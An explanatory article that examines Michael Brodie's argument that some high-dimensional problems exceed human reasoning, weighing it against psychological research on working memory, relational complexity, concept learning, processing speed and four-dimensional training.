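# The limits of human reasoning in high-dimensional and very large problems, and whether machine learning can extend them

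## What is the argument that some problems are too large for human reasoning?

A person can hold only a few things in mind at once, and many of the problems people most want to solve have far more parts than that. The behaviour of a living cell, an economy or the weather depends on thousands of quantities that affect one another. Scientists cope by having different groups study different parts of such a problem, and somebody later puts the results together. Since the 2010s, programs that learn from data have made accurate predictions on some problems where this method had made slow progress, such as what shape a protein folds into. Several writers have concluded that some problems are too large for human reasoning and that machines can tackle them.

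Michael Brodie, a computer scientist at Harvard, has made this argument more explicitly than most. It first appeared in *A data science axiology* (Brodie, 2023), and *A framework for understanding data science* (Brodie, 2024) restated it with slightly different figures.

### The terms

A variable is a property of a problem that can take different values, such as the temperature of an oven. Statisticians call a variable a factor when an experimenter sets its value on purpose, and they call the result the experimenter measures the response. *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, uses these terms. A case is a choice of one value for every variable. A baker who can use butter or oil, a hot oven or a cool one, and rested or unrested dough has three two-valued variables and eight cases.

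If resting the dough improves a loaf made with butter but spoils one made with oil, the two variables interact, because the effect of resting depends on the fat. The order of an interaction is the number of variables it involves. Three variables allow three interactions of order two and one of order three, and NIST notes that experimenters often leave out the order-three interaction for simplicity. Ten variables allow 45 interactions of order two, 120 of order three, and 1,013 across all orders.

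Dimension is the number of variables needed to describe one item of data or one state of a system. A point on a map has two dimensions. A greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million, one for the brightness of each pixel.

Decomposition means dividing a problem into parts, solving each part separately and combining the answers. The baker decomposes by finding the best fat first and then the best oven temperature, which works if the best temperature does not depend on the fat.

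A learned model is a program, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Engineers choose the network's general form, and a training procedure adjusts its many numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the examples. Brodie distinguishes conventional data science from this newer kind by who does the learning. In conventional data science, people learn from the data and write down what they have learned, as experts do when they design a weather simulation, while in the newer kind an algorithm does the learning.

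### How fast the numbers grow

Each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of cases, because every existing case splits into two. N variables therefore have 2^N cases. Someone who checked one case a second without stopping would need 17 minutes for ten variables and 34 years for thirty.

The number of possible yes/no rules grows much faster than the number of cases. A rule over N variables gives an answer for every case, such as whether a particular loaf will rise. Each of the 2^N cases has two possible answers, so the number of different rules is 2 multiplied by itself 2^N times, or 2^(2^N).

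| Yes/no variables | Cases | Possible yes/no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | a number of about 323 million digits |

The number of possible rules matters when learning a rule from examples. In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of learning which days are good for tennis. The sky takes three values, and temperature, humidity and wind take two each, so there are 24 kinds of day and 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible rules. A learner that rules out none of them in advance learns nothing about one kind of day from the others. However many kinds it has seen, exactly half of the rules that still fit classify any unseen kind as good for tennis, so it has to see all 24. With forty yes/no variables, it would have to see more than a trillion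 cases.

A learner can make the search manageable by excluding most rules from the start. If it considers only rules that require particular values for some variables and ignore the rest, the tennis problem starts with 109 candidates, including the rule that no day is good. With forty variables, about 64 examples could be enough if each one eliminates half of the remaining candidates and the true rule has this simple form. Yudkowsky concludes that learning consists almost entirely of such prior restrictions, and that this holds for any mind with bounded computing power, human or not.

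### Four kinds of largeness

Brodie's examples of size include positions in the board game Go, experiments with ten factors, the galaxies, and neural networks with more than a trillion parameters. These are large in different ways, and the argument conflates at least four kinds of size.

Go has about 10^170 board configurations, by Brodie's figure. But having many cases does not necessarily make a problem too large for human reasoning. Thirty switches that each control one lamp have about a billion settings, and a single sentence can describe them all.

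A problem can also have many interacting variables. If the effect of each of the same thirty switches in a building depended on the positions of a dozen others, with no pattern to the dependence, the number of settings would not change, but no single sentence could describe what they all do. The mathematician Warren Weaver wrote in *Science and Complexity* (1948) that physical science before 1900 dealt largely with "two-variable problems of simplicity", and that such problems were less often the significant ones in the life sciences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses cell biology, with its thousands of interacting parts, as the example of a system that human scientists cannot master unaided.

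A problem can also be large because solving it takes many steps. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million one-digit multiplications, each of which a child could do. At one per second, the whole job would take more than eleven days, and almost anyone would make a mistake along the way. Some mathematical proofs are also long chains of easy steps, so Brodie's extension of the argument to mathematics includes this kind of size too.

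Some magnitudes are also hard to imagine. Brodie asks the reader to think of the Earth and the Sun as two of 200 billion bodies in the Milky Way, and of the Milky Way as one of 200 billion galaxies. It is hard to get a feeling for how big these numbers are, even though astronomers calculate with them every day and the exercise involves no interactions between the bodies. *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception* (2017) measured some of this difficulty. Students who estimated the positions of numbers missed by 11.73 mm on average at the scale of millions and by 22.87 mm at the scale of billions. Practice seems to help. After a classroom activity with immediate feedback, the error at the scale of billions was about the same as at the scale of millions.

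Another of Brodie's tests is to try to reason in four or five dimensions. People can easily work with that many variables using algebra, so the test mostly shows a limit on what they can picture.

Brodie compares experiments with fewer than ten factors to a language model with a trillion parameters, but the two counts are not directly comparable. A factor is a property of the problem, while a parameter is an adjustable number inside the model that solves it. The number of factors is more comparable to the dimension of the model's input data.

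### Brodie's argument, premise by premise

Brodie makes the argument in a few dense paragraphs and does not number the steps. In order, they come to something like this:

1. Human concepts and human reasoning work at a small scale.
2. People therefore divide large problems, and knowledge itself, into parts of manageable size.
3. An experiment on N factors requires 2^N cases, so most experiments use few factors.
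4. The same bound applies to all human reasoning.
5. Learned models have no human concepts.
6. They may therefore be free of the limits that come with human concepts.

The conclusion is that learned models can find patterns, and solve problems, that lie beyond people and beyond science as people have practised it.

The opening premise is empirical. Psychologists have measured how many things a person can keep track of, but Brodie relies on the exercises with dimensions and galaxies instead of those measurements.

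Anyone can observe that people divide problems and that universities have departments. The premise about division is also that they do so because human minds are small, which is still an empirical claim but much harder to test. King makes the same causal claim about the organisation of science, that disciplines exist because nobody can master all of it.

The premise about experiments includes a mathematical claim, that N yes/no factors have 2^N combinations, and a claim about method, that an experimenter must evaluate every one. The reason for the second claim is that factors can interact. For three factors, a model with every term included has eight unknown numbers: one constant, three separate effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. There are also eight combinations, and the two counts are equal for any N. So an experimenter who rules out no interaction in advance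 cannot work out the result for any combination from the others. Designs with fewer runs depend on ruling some interactions out.

How many factors scientists use is an empirical question, but neither of Brodie's two statements cites a source for its figures, and the figures differ slightly. *A data science axiology* puts most doctoral projects at fewer than four factors, with 16 cases, and most experiments at fewer than ten, with 1,024. Fewer than four yes/no factors would give at most eight cases. The restatement gives four factors as the typical number, which does produce 16 cases. Brodie also says in the restatement that experiments stay small "for practical reasons", and mentions the physical labour and time they require, so the limit comes from laboratory work as well as from human reasoning.

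Brodie concedes that the argument starts from the scientific method but says it "applies equally to all human reasoning, e.g., mathematics". A laboratory needs a trial for every case, whereas a few lines of mathematics can prove that the angles of any flat triangle add up to 180 degrees, and there are infinitely many triangles. Whether such a proof is a small piece of reasoning or an infinitely large one depends on how the size of reasoning is defined, so this premise is at least partly philosophical. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) agrees that cognitive limits have shaped mathematics but argues that they are useful, because when a well-posed problem exceeds mathematicians' capacity, these limits push them to invent a more compact formalism that brings it within reach.

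Brodie first claims that learned models lack human concepts "as far as we know", and later repeats the claim without that qualification. The later version uses the example of a network that labels photographs of bananas. The network maps certain images to a certain label, but in Brodie's view it knows nothing about bananas or English. Brodie adds that words like "learn", "infer" and "reason" are only rough analogies when people apply them to such programs. Researchers can test part of this premise by looking inside a network for something that corresponds to a human concept. The rest depends on what it takes to have a concept, which is a philosophical question.

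The final step is worded most cautiously. Brodie gives two well-known accounts of human limits as examples: bounded rationality, in which people short of time and information settle for a satisfactory choice, and prospect theory, which describes how people depart from ideal choice under risk. A system "devoid of human reasoning", Brodie writes, "may be devoid of such limitations". This inference from lacking human concepts to lacking human limits is philosophical, and only testing can show whether a particular model does better than people on a particular problem. Brodie calls the scale of learned models "unfathomed", meaning possibly enormous and with limits that nobody knows, but does not say that the models have no limits. Some of those limits are mathematical and apply to any learner, as the count of possible rules shows.

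Others have made the claim with less supporting argument. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) claims that AI can address domains "far too high-dimensional for humans to solve or represent using conventional methods", and names quantum mechanics and biology as fields with early applications. King expects machines that automate science to work without the limits that people organised science around.

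### The price

Brodie writes that the gain comes with drawbacks. The results of learned models are probabilistic and can be fragile, and the correlations they contain need not be causal. Nobody can prove the results complete or correct, and they come without explanations.

The companion paper, Brodie's *Defining data science* (2023), distinguishes between an explanation, which verifies that the method solved the problem it was meant to solve, and an interpretation, which validates the result as an answer to the original question. On Brodie's account, a scientific experiment's design supplies the explanation and its hypothesis supplies the interpretation, but a learned model comes with neither, so people have to construct both from outside the model. His example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Confidence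 in its predictions comes from expert knowledge and from laboratory methods such as cryo-electron microscopy, which images molecules directly.

This rules out some uses. *A data science axiology* lists predicting failures at nuclear power plants, where no dataset contains enough information, and medical problems in which no risk is acceptable. It also contrasts science, which is better at knowing, with data science, which is better at learning. Calling an unexplained and unprovable result "knowledge" is a philosophical decision, and Brodie uses the word inconsistently, sometimes in quotation marks and sometimes without them.

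Brodie leaves open whether learned models will always be inscrutable. They may be inscrutable by nature, or researchers may develop a theory of them after some decades, just as physicists eventually worked out how elementary particles get their mass.

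## How many things can a person reason about at once?

Brodie illustrates the small scale of human reasoning with galaxies and extra dimensions, but psychologists have been measuring its limits since the 1950s. They have tested how many items a person can remember, how many variables a person can relate to one another, and how quickly a person can make choices.

### Seven items or four

The best-known figure is seven, from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which brought together two kinds of experiment. People who heard a list once could repeat about seven digits or words, and people who had to identify tones by pitch began to confuse them when there were more than about six. Miller measured memory in chunks. A chunk is several items that a person has learned to treat as one, so the letters B, B and C are a single chunk to anyone who knows the BBC.

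Nelson Cowan (2001) later put the limit at about four chunks, counting only experiments in which it was clear how many separate chunks people were holding. His *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010) gives three to five meaningful items for young adults. The number depends on the task. In Superbia‑Guimarães and Cowan's *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026), 181 people had to recall up to four sets of items, usually of different kinds, and they remembered more than people usually do with a single set. Morra, Patella and Muscella's *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (2024) describes experiments still trying to find out why one well-supported model has four units and another has seven.

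Researchers also disagree about what limits working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember word lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes on longer lists, mostly by giving a word from the wrong place in the list and rarely by giving a word that wasn't on it. Oberauer concluded that the limit applies to the links between words and their places, not to the words themselves. Cowan has questioned that conclusion, and *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists at least seven competing accounts of the limit.

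### Counting what has to be considered together

Remembering things is only part of reasoning about them. Someone adding 79 and 86 mentally has to store the result for the units while working on the tens. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) pointed out that storing such a result need not interfere with the ongoing calculation. It proposed measuring the difficulty of reasoning by relational complexity, the number of variables a person has to relate to one another in a single step.

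If the choice of a restaurant depends only on money, there are two variables to relate, the money and the restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to people with plenty of money, there are three. If hunger also makes people extravagant, unless they are really poor, there are four. Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that adults can relate about four variables at once, which they described as a soft limit. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two variables and most five-year-olds three.

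A long task can be easy on this measure. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none of them involves much. What matters is the most demanding single step. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but the reader has to work out who saw, who met, who slept, and who was on the receiving end, more or less all together. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

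People get around the limit in two ways. One is segmentation, or splitting a task into steps and doing them one after another. The other is conceptual chunking, or replacing several related variables with one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates distance and time. A driver can read speed from a dial as a single number, but cannot tell from that number alone how the speed would change if the same trip took longer.

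Splitting and chunking make the theory harder to test. If somebody solves a problem with six variables, a defender of the four-variable limit can always suggest that the person did one or the other. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone made this objection and called the two processes theoretical loopholes. Halford and colleagues replied in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* that people cannot judge interacting variables separately, so the structure of a task restricts when they can split it. They also accepted that researchers must establish how people do a task before counting its variables.

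The reply shows how much this can matter with a puzzle that many people find surprisingly hard: "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" If x is tomorrow and the days are numbered from Sunday as 1, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which anyone who remembers school algebra can solve in a few small steps. The answer is 4, or Wednesday. The two problems are mathematically identical, but people solve them in different steps.

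### Reading interactions from graphs

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005) tried to design a task that people could neither split nor chunk. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem showed bar graphs of invented results on an everyday topic and an incomplete description in words. Participants had to complete the description so that it matched the graphs. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were.

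One topic was cake. A description might say that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. In a three-way interaction, a third variable such as icing would change how much flavour affects the preference for freshness. In a four-way interaction, a fourth variable would change the effect of the icing. To get the description right, people have to consider the variables together, because the effect of each depends on the others. The data were invented, so participants had no ready-made chunk to use.

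Problems with more variables also have more bars, so they might be harder only because there is more to read. The researchers controlled for this by comparing one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions. Both had eight bars and descriptions of about the same length. The researchers compared four-way and three-way problems the same way.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones. On a five-way interaction, they did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, they also became less confident and made comments such as "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process together.

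The 1998 theory and the 2005 study count variables differently. The theory includes the variable that the others affect, so a three-way interaction relates four variables and a four-way interaction relates five. The study counts a four-way interaction as four. The wording of the descriptions may account for the difference, since it encouraged participants to treat "prefers fresh to frozen" as a single thing. The limit is close to four either way, but a difference of one matters when the total is so small.

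The experiment is also evidence about reasoning in the head, with unfamiliar material. A four-way interaction between yes/no variables has 16 bars. Someone with a pencil can subtract them in pairs to get eight differences, subtract those in pairs to get four, and continue until one number is left. This takes 15 subtractions, or 31 for a five-way interaction, each involving only two numbers. Halford said in University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) that all these levels of complexity are "logically possible" even if people cannot manage them mentally. He also said that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world, but that claim goes well beyond what an experiment with 30 people reading bar graphs can support.

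The type of graph might also matter. Peebles and Ali (2009) asked people to interpret graphs of only three variables. Many of those who saw line graphs misread them or could not interpret them at all, while those who saw bar graphs did not make these errors. So people can fail well below the supposed limit when the display is unhelpful, and a display better than bar graphs might help them with four or five variables.

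Halford had a more practical worry about people who do work such as coordinating firefighting. When overloaded, they might get stuck, which is at least obvious, or they might simplify the problem by leaving out some variables and make the wrong decision.

### Why some rules are harder than others

Two problems with the same number of variables can differ greatly in difficulty. In 1961, the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules about objects with three yes/no features. There are eight such objects, and each rule picks out four of them. This gives 70 possible rules, which fall into six types when rules that differ only in which feature plays which role are grouped together. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

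Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) proposed that the difficulty of learning a rule depends on the length of its shortest formula. A formula may use "and", "or" and "not", and its length is the number of times it mentions a feature. "Small and dark, or small and light" has four mentions, but it means the same as "small", so the shortest formula for this rule has a length of one. The table gives Feldman's formulas for rules about objects that are small or large, round or square, and dark or light.

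| Type | Which objects belong | Length |
|---|---|---|
| I | small | 1 |
| II | small and square, or large and round | 4 |
| III | small and not (round and dark), or large and square and dark | 6 |
| IV | small and not (round and dark), or large and square and light | 6 |
| V | small and not (round and dark), or large and round and dark | 6 |
| VI | large and (square and dark, or round and light), or small and (square and light, or round and dark) | 10 |

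The lengths increase in the same order as the difficulty. But finding the shortest formula is computationally hard, so Feldman used approximate methods, and two of these formulas can be shortened. Type III can be written as "small and light, or square and dark", which has only four mentions. Type IV consists of the objects with at least two of the features small, square and light, which can be expressed in five mentions. With these corrections, types II and III have the same length although people find type III harder, so the match is no longer exact.

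A formula's length also depends on which words it may use. Type VI contains exactly the objects with an even number of the features large, round and dark, so someone who thinks to count features can describe the hardest rule in one short sentence.

Feldman's own experiment went beyond these six types, testing all 41 types of rule that pick out two, three or four objects from those with three or four yes/no features. The 215 participants learned about imaginary species of amoeba whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. They first saw every possible amoeba on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of the species. Then they saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say which belonged.

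People made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples" than when the larger group was, even though the same rule separated the groups. Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in how well people did. Feldman suggested that unknown strategies and other processing factors explained the rest. The share of variation that formula length explained within a family of rules ranged from 37% to 98% across the six families.

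These results don't establish an upper limit on human reasoning. People had only seconds to study each rule, none of the rules involved more than four features, and performance declined gradually. Feldman concluded that some problems with few variables are hard because their rules are mathematically complex, not because of some peculiarly human bias. If that is right, any learner that looks for a short description will have trouble with rules that lack one, whether or not it has human concepts.

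### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10^9 bits per second.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers pick out one possibility from 2^10, or 1,024. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Meister described the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. To estimate it, the researchers work out how many different outcomes a person doing a task could have produced in a given time, allowing for some being more likely than others.

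Typing is their main example. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and they assume five characters per word. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to be worth five or six bits. But English is highly predictable. After "q" the next letter is nearly always "u", and a reader can often guess the end of a word from its beginning. Once this predictability is taken into account, a character carries only about one bit:

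2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they really do rely on the predictability.

Other activities give similar results. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspect it first, then solve it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so taking in one of them means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a deck of cards at about 18 bits per second. Estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 bits per second is a rough order of magnitude.

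The figure for the senses comes from the eye. One cone, a light-sensitive cell that works in daylight, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about six million cones, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries no more than a tenth of that to the brain. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite another estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the retina's output. The gap between the senses and behaviour is therefore a factor of 100 million if measured at the cones, but perhaps one million at the optic nerve.

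The main dispute is over which information to count. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist presses the keys, because it makes no difference to the text. Xie and Alanwar report an objection by Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that the unconscious control of movement carries most of the information that passes through a person. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, though, he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight".

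Reasoning is mostly conscious, so this objection does not exempt it from the estimated limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more relevant doubt. The estimates come from behaviour, so they could miss a faster stream of plans or meanings that people never express. Zheng and Meister think this stream is an illusion, in which people can have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second and mistake this for having them all. They note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. But nobody has measured the inner stream directly.

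Even if the figure is right, it is a speed, so it doesn't limit how complicated a thought can be. A slow worker can still finish a large job by working longer, unless the job would take more than a lifetime. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 3,500 years to take in a yes/no rule over forty binary variables if the rule had no pattern, because it would consist of about a trillion separate answers. A rule over the same variables that had a short description might take a few seconds to read.

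### Experts against formulas

A doctor or a parole board may have a dozen pieces of information about each case and years of experience in using them. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared such experts with simple statistical formulas. In all but one, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

William Grove and colleagues found much the same in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), which covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate.

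Even crude formulas can predict better than people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which graduate students predicted other graduate students' grades from ten measures, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.33 on average, where 1 would be perfect. Putting the ten measures on a common scale and adding them up gave 0.60. Formulas with random weights reached 0.51, as long as each measure counted in the right direction.

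Much of the students' trouble seems to have been inconsistency, which can affect predictions from two variables as well as from ten. Dawes reported that researchers fitted a formula to each student's own predictions, so that it gave each measure roughly the weight the student had given it. The formulas reached 0.50, far better than the students themselves. They used the students' own opinions about what mattered but applied them the same way every time. Difficulty thinking about ten things at once may also be part of the explanation.

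These studies also don't test the limit that Halford and colleagues measured. A formula that adds ten numbers contains no interactions, so a person with a pencil could work through it one number at a time. People chose the ten measures and knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. The formulas still left a lot unexplained, since a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in the students' grades.

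## Does a limit on one mind bound what people can ever understand?

Someone who can relate only about four variables at once may still come to understand a problem with forty, given time, paper and colleagues. Psychologists have measured limits on what a person can think about in one moment. Brodie's argument depends on there being a limit to what people can ever know, which follows from the measured limits only if methods of compensating for a small working memory eventually fail.

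### Learning patterns

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. With randomly placed pieces, the master did no better than the beginner, so the master's advantage did not come from a generally better memory.

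In another task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and the researchers recorded which pieces they placed after each glance. Pieces placed after the same glance tended to be related, for example because one defended another. When players worked from memory, they also placed pieces in groups, separated by longer pauses. Chase and Simon treated each group as a chunk. *Expert Chess Memory* describes a later version of the experiments, which confirmed that a two-second pause marks the boundary between chunks. The masters in that study used substantially larger chunks than the master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study.

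A master knows about 50,000 of these patterns, by the usual estimate. Later experiments found that strong players have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

Four chunks can therefore contain far more than four pieces. But chunks take years to learn, and they help only where patterns recur.

### Keeping results outside the head

Players of the video game Tetris fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but only about a third of a second on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players therefore often rotate the shape on the screen to see whether it fits. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used this example in *The Extended Mind* (1998) to argue that if something outside the head does a job that would count as thinking inside the head, it is part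 of the person's thinking. On this view, the notebook of a man with Alzheimer's disease can be part of his memory if he always carries it, consults it readily and trusts what he finds there.

Critics object that a notebook can help someone think without being part of the person's mind, just as a ladder helps someone reach a shelf without being part of the arm. Clark and Chalmers reply that what matters is the job the notebook does, not whether it is inside the skull. This dispute makes little difference to how much people can find out. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science*, point out that nobody has to accept the extended mind to see that writing, mathematics and computers let people do things they could not do in their heads. Scientists could not model the climate without these tools, for example.

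There is also a mathematical reason why a small working memory need not limit what someone can calculate. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table, writes a symbol and moves one square. Its only other memory is which of a few states it is in. With the right table and enough tape, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A person with a pencil could do the same by following the table.

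This result doesn't limit how long the calculation can take, and people don't live long enough to finish most large calculations. Computers remove much of that difficulty. Riegler (1998), in an earlier article also called *The end of science*, describes what computers do as "externalized deductions", free of the limits of short-term memory. But someone who receives the result of a billion steps has not followed them.

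### Dividing the work

The largest example in mathematics is a theorem about symmetry. A square has eight symmetries, ways of turning it or flipping it over so that it fits back into its own outline. Doing any two in a row has the same result as one of the eight, and each can be undone. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 groups that belong to no family.

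Ruelle (2022), in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, puts the length of the proof at around 10,000 to 20,000 pages, spread over many papers. One important step, the odd order theorem of 1963, took 255 pages, which mathematicians at the time considered very long. About a hundred people contributed to the proof, and each could work on one type of group and rely on other people's results for the rest.

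Dividing the work this way also made gaps harder to notice. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the project, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in more than 1,200 pages.

Boudry and colleagues make a similar point about physics. They think the scientific community understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, although probably no single scientist does. One objection is that only individuals understand things, and if each person in a community understands one part, there may be nobody who understands the whole. Boudry and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that this is a prejudice that comes from admiring the lone genius who has worked everything out. The reply is convincing if understanding means being able to use a result, correct it and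 answer questions about it, since a community can do all of these. It is less convincing if understanding means seeing how the parts fit together, because an individual has to do that.

### Practising in four dimensions

Brodie's test of reasoning in four or five dimensions can start from an ordinary cube, which has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Sliding the cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a hypercube, also called a tesseract. The hypercube has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. It has 32 edges, 12 from each position and 8 traced out by the moving corners. It has 24 faces, 6 from each position and 12 traced out by the moving edges. Each further slide in a new perpendicular direction doubles the number of corners, so a ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024, one for each combination of values of ten yes/no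 variables.

Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract to distinguish representational access from imaginative access. Mathematicians have representational access because they can describe the tesseract accurately and work out its properties. Most people, probably including most mathematicians, lack imaginative access because they cannot picture it the way they picture a cube.

Several experiments have tested whether people can acquire some of this second ability. *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (Aflalo and Graziano, 2008) describes a computer maze that five adults played at home, usually for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks. The maze was a corridor with four straight sections and three right-angled bends. One bend went left or right, one up or down, and one in a fourth direction that the researchers labelled hot and cold and marked with red and blue. At the far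 end, players had to point straight back to the start, which they could no longer see.

Pointing at random would give an average error of 90 degrees. But a player who understood only three dimensions could do much better by pointing to the beginning of the second section and ignoring the first. If all four sections had the same length, the error would be exactly 30 degrees. For the mazes in the experiment, a simulated player who did this perfectly was wrong by 28 degrees on average.

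Four of the five people beat the simulated player, with average errors of 8 to 17 degrees over their last ten mazes. One reached that level within about 30 mazes, and another needed about 160. The fifth still had an error of 28 degrees when they stopped after 164 mazes.

Michael Ambinder and colleagues (2009) used virtual reality to show four adults four-dimensional versions of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. The participants judged lengths and angles without being told whether they were right. The true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in their judgements, depending on the person and the task. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) reviews this study and three others.

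Ranxiao Frances Wang (2014) objected that a length has only one dimension and an angle only two, so neither task requires understanding four dimensions. She asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, and again their estimates rose with the true values. In a study by Miwa and colleagues (2018), people explored a hypercube for up to three hours and then had to find their way between points around it. Of the 12 who started, eight reached at least 70% of the points, three did poorly and one dropped out.

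The more recent studies used virtual-reality headsets. In *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (2023), six students, one of them an author, saw pairs of moving shapes and judged which one kept its shape as it turned. One student scored close to chance. The other five did about as well with hypercubes as with ordinary cubes, and when they could move their heads, their overall scores ranged from just under 90% to 100%. The researchers called this "3 1/2 D perception" because people could use four-dimensional information but gave no sign of fully experiencing a four-dimensional object.

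Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021), in *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, studied a much larger group of 70 people, who turned hypercubes with hand-held controllers. The practice helped people with and without mathematical training, but the researchers were surprised that it helped the trained people more. Knowing the formal description of a hypercube may have helped them develop a feel for it.

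The main doubt about these studies is whether people solved the tasks by picturing four dimensions. Wang has argued that players could work out the way back through the maze with algebra, and other researchers have disputed whether estimating hypervolume requires a four-dimensional picture. Aflalo and Graziano answer that every turn in their maze mixed the four directions, so players could not treat the fourth as a separate quantity and add it at the end. This rules out the simplest shortcut, but players could still have kept careful track of their moves without picturing four dimensions. Most of the studies also had very few participants.

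The method people used hardly matters for Brodie's argument, though, because even if they used algebra, they were still reasoning in four dimensions. The experiments are weaker evidence that people can reason in many more dimensions. *Defining data science* argues that people used to fewer than ten dimensions cannot reason in billions, and nobody has trained anyone on anything close to that number. But Brodie allows that an intuition for such reasoning may develop over decades.

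### Are some truths out of reach?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds cannot grasp the answers to certain problems, above all how the brain produces consciousness. Boudry and colleagues explain that, in his view, people understand things by analysing them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements interact. McGinn thinks consciousness cannot be understood this way. The answer would be natural, in his view, and only the way human minds are built would keep people from understanding it.

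Boudry and colleagues object that to be sure people can never understand consciousness, McGinn would already have to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works and why the two do not match. He would also have to show that no future combination of tools could help. They add that much of his evidence is about how confusing the problem feels, but quantum mechanics confuses physicists too and still makes extremely accurate predictions.

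Boudry and colleagues mention a more modest position, held by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel, that people are also ignorant of why the problem seems mysterious. This is more consistent, but it gives up McGinn's reason for thinking that the problem is unsolvable rather than just unsolved. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that makes some thoughts impossible for it. If he is right, some thoughts are also impossible for a learned model, although they might not be the same ones that are impossible for people.

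The astronomer Martin Rees points out that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and he sees no reason why human brains, which have changed little since people lived on the savannah, should be able to understand every important feature of reality.

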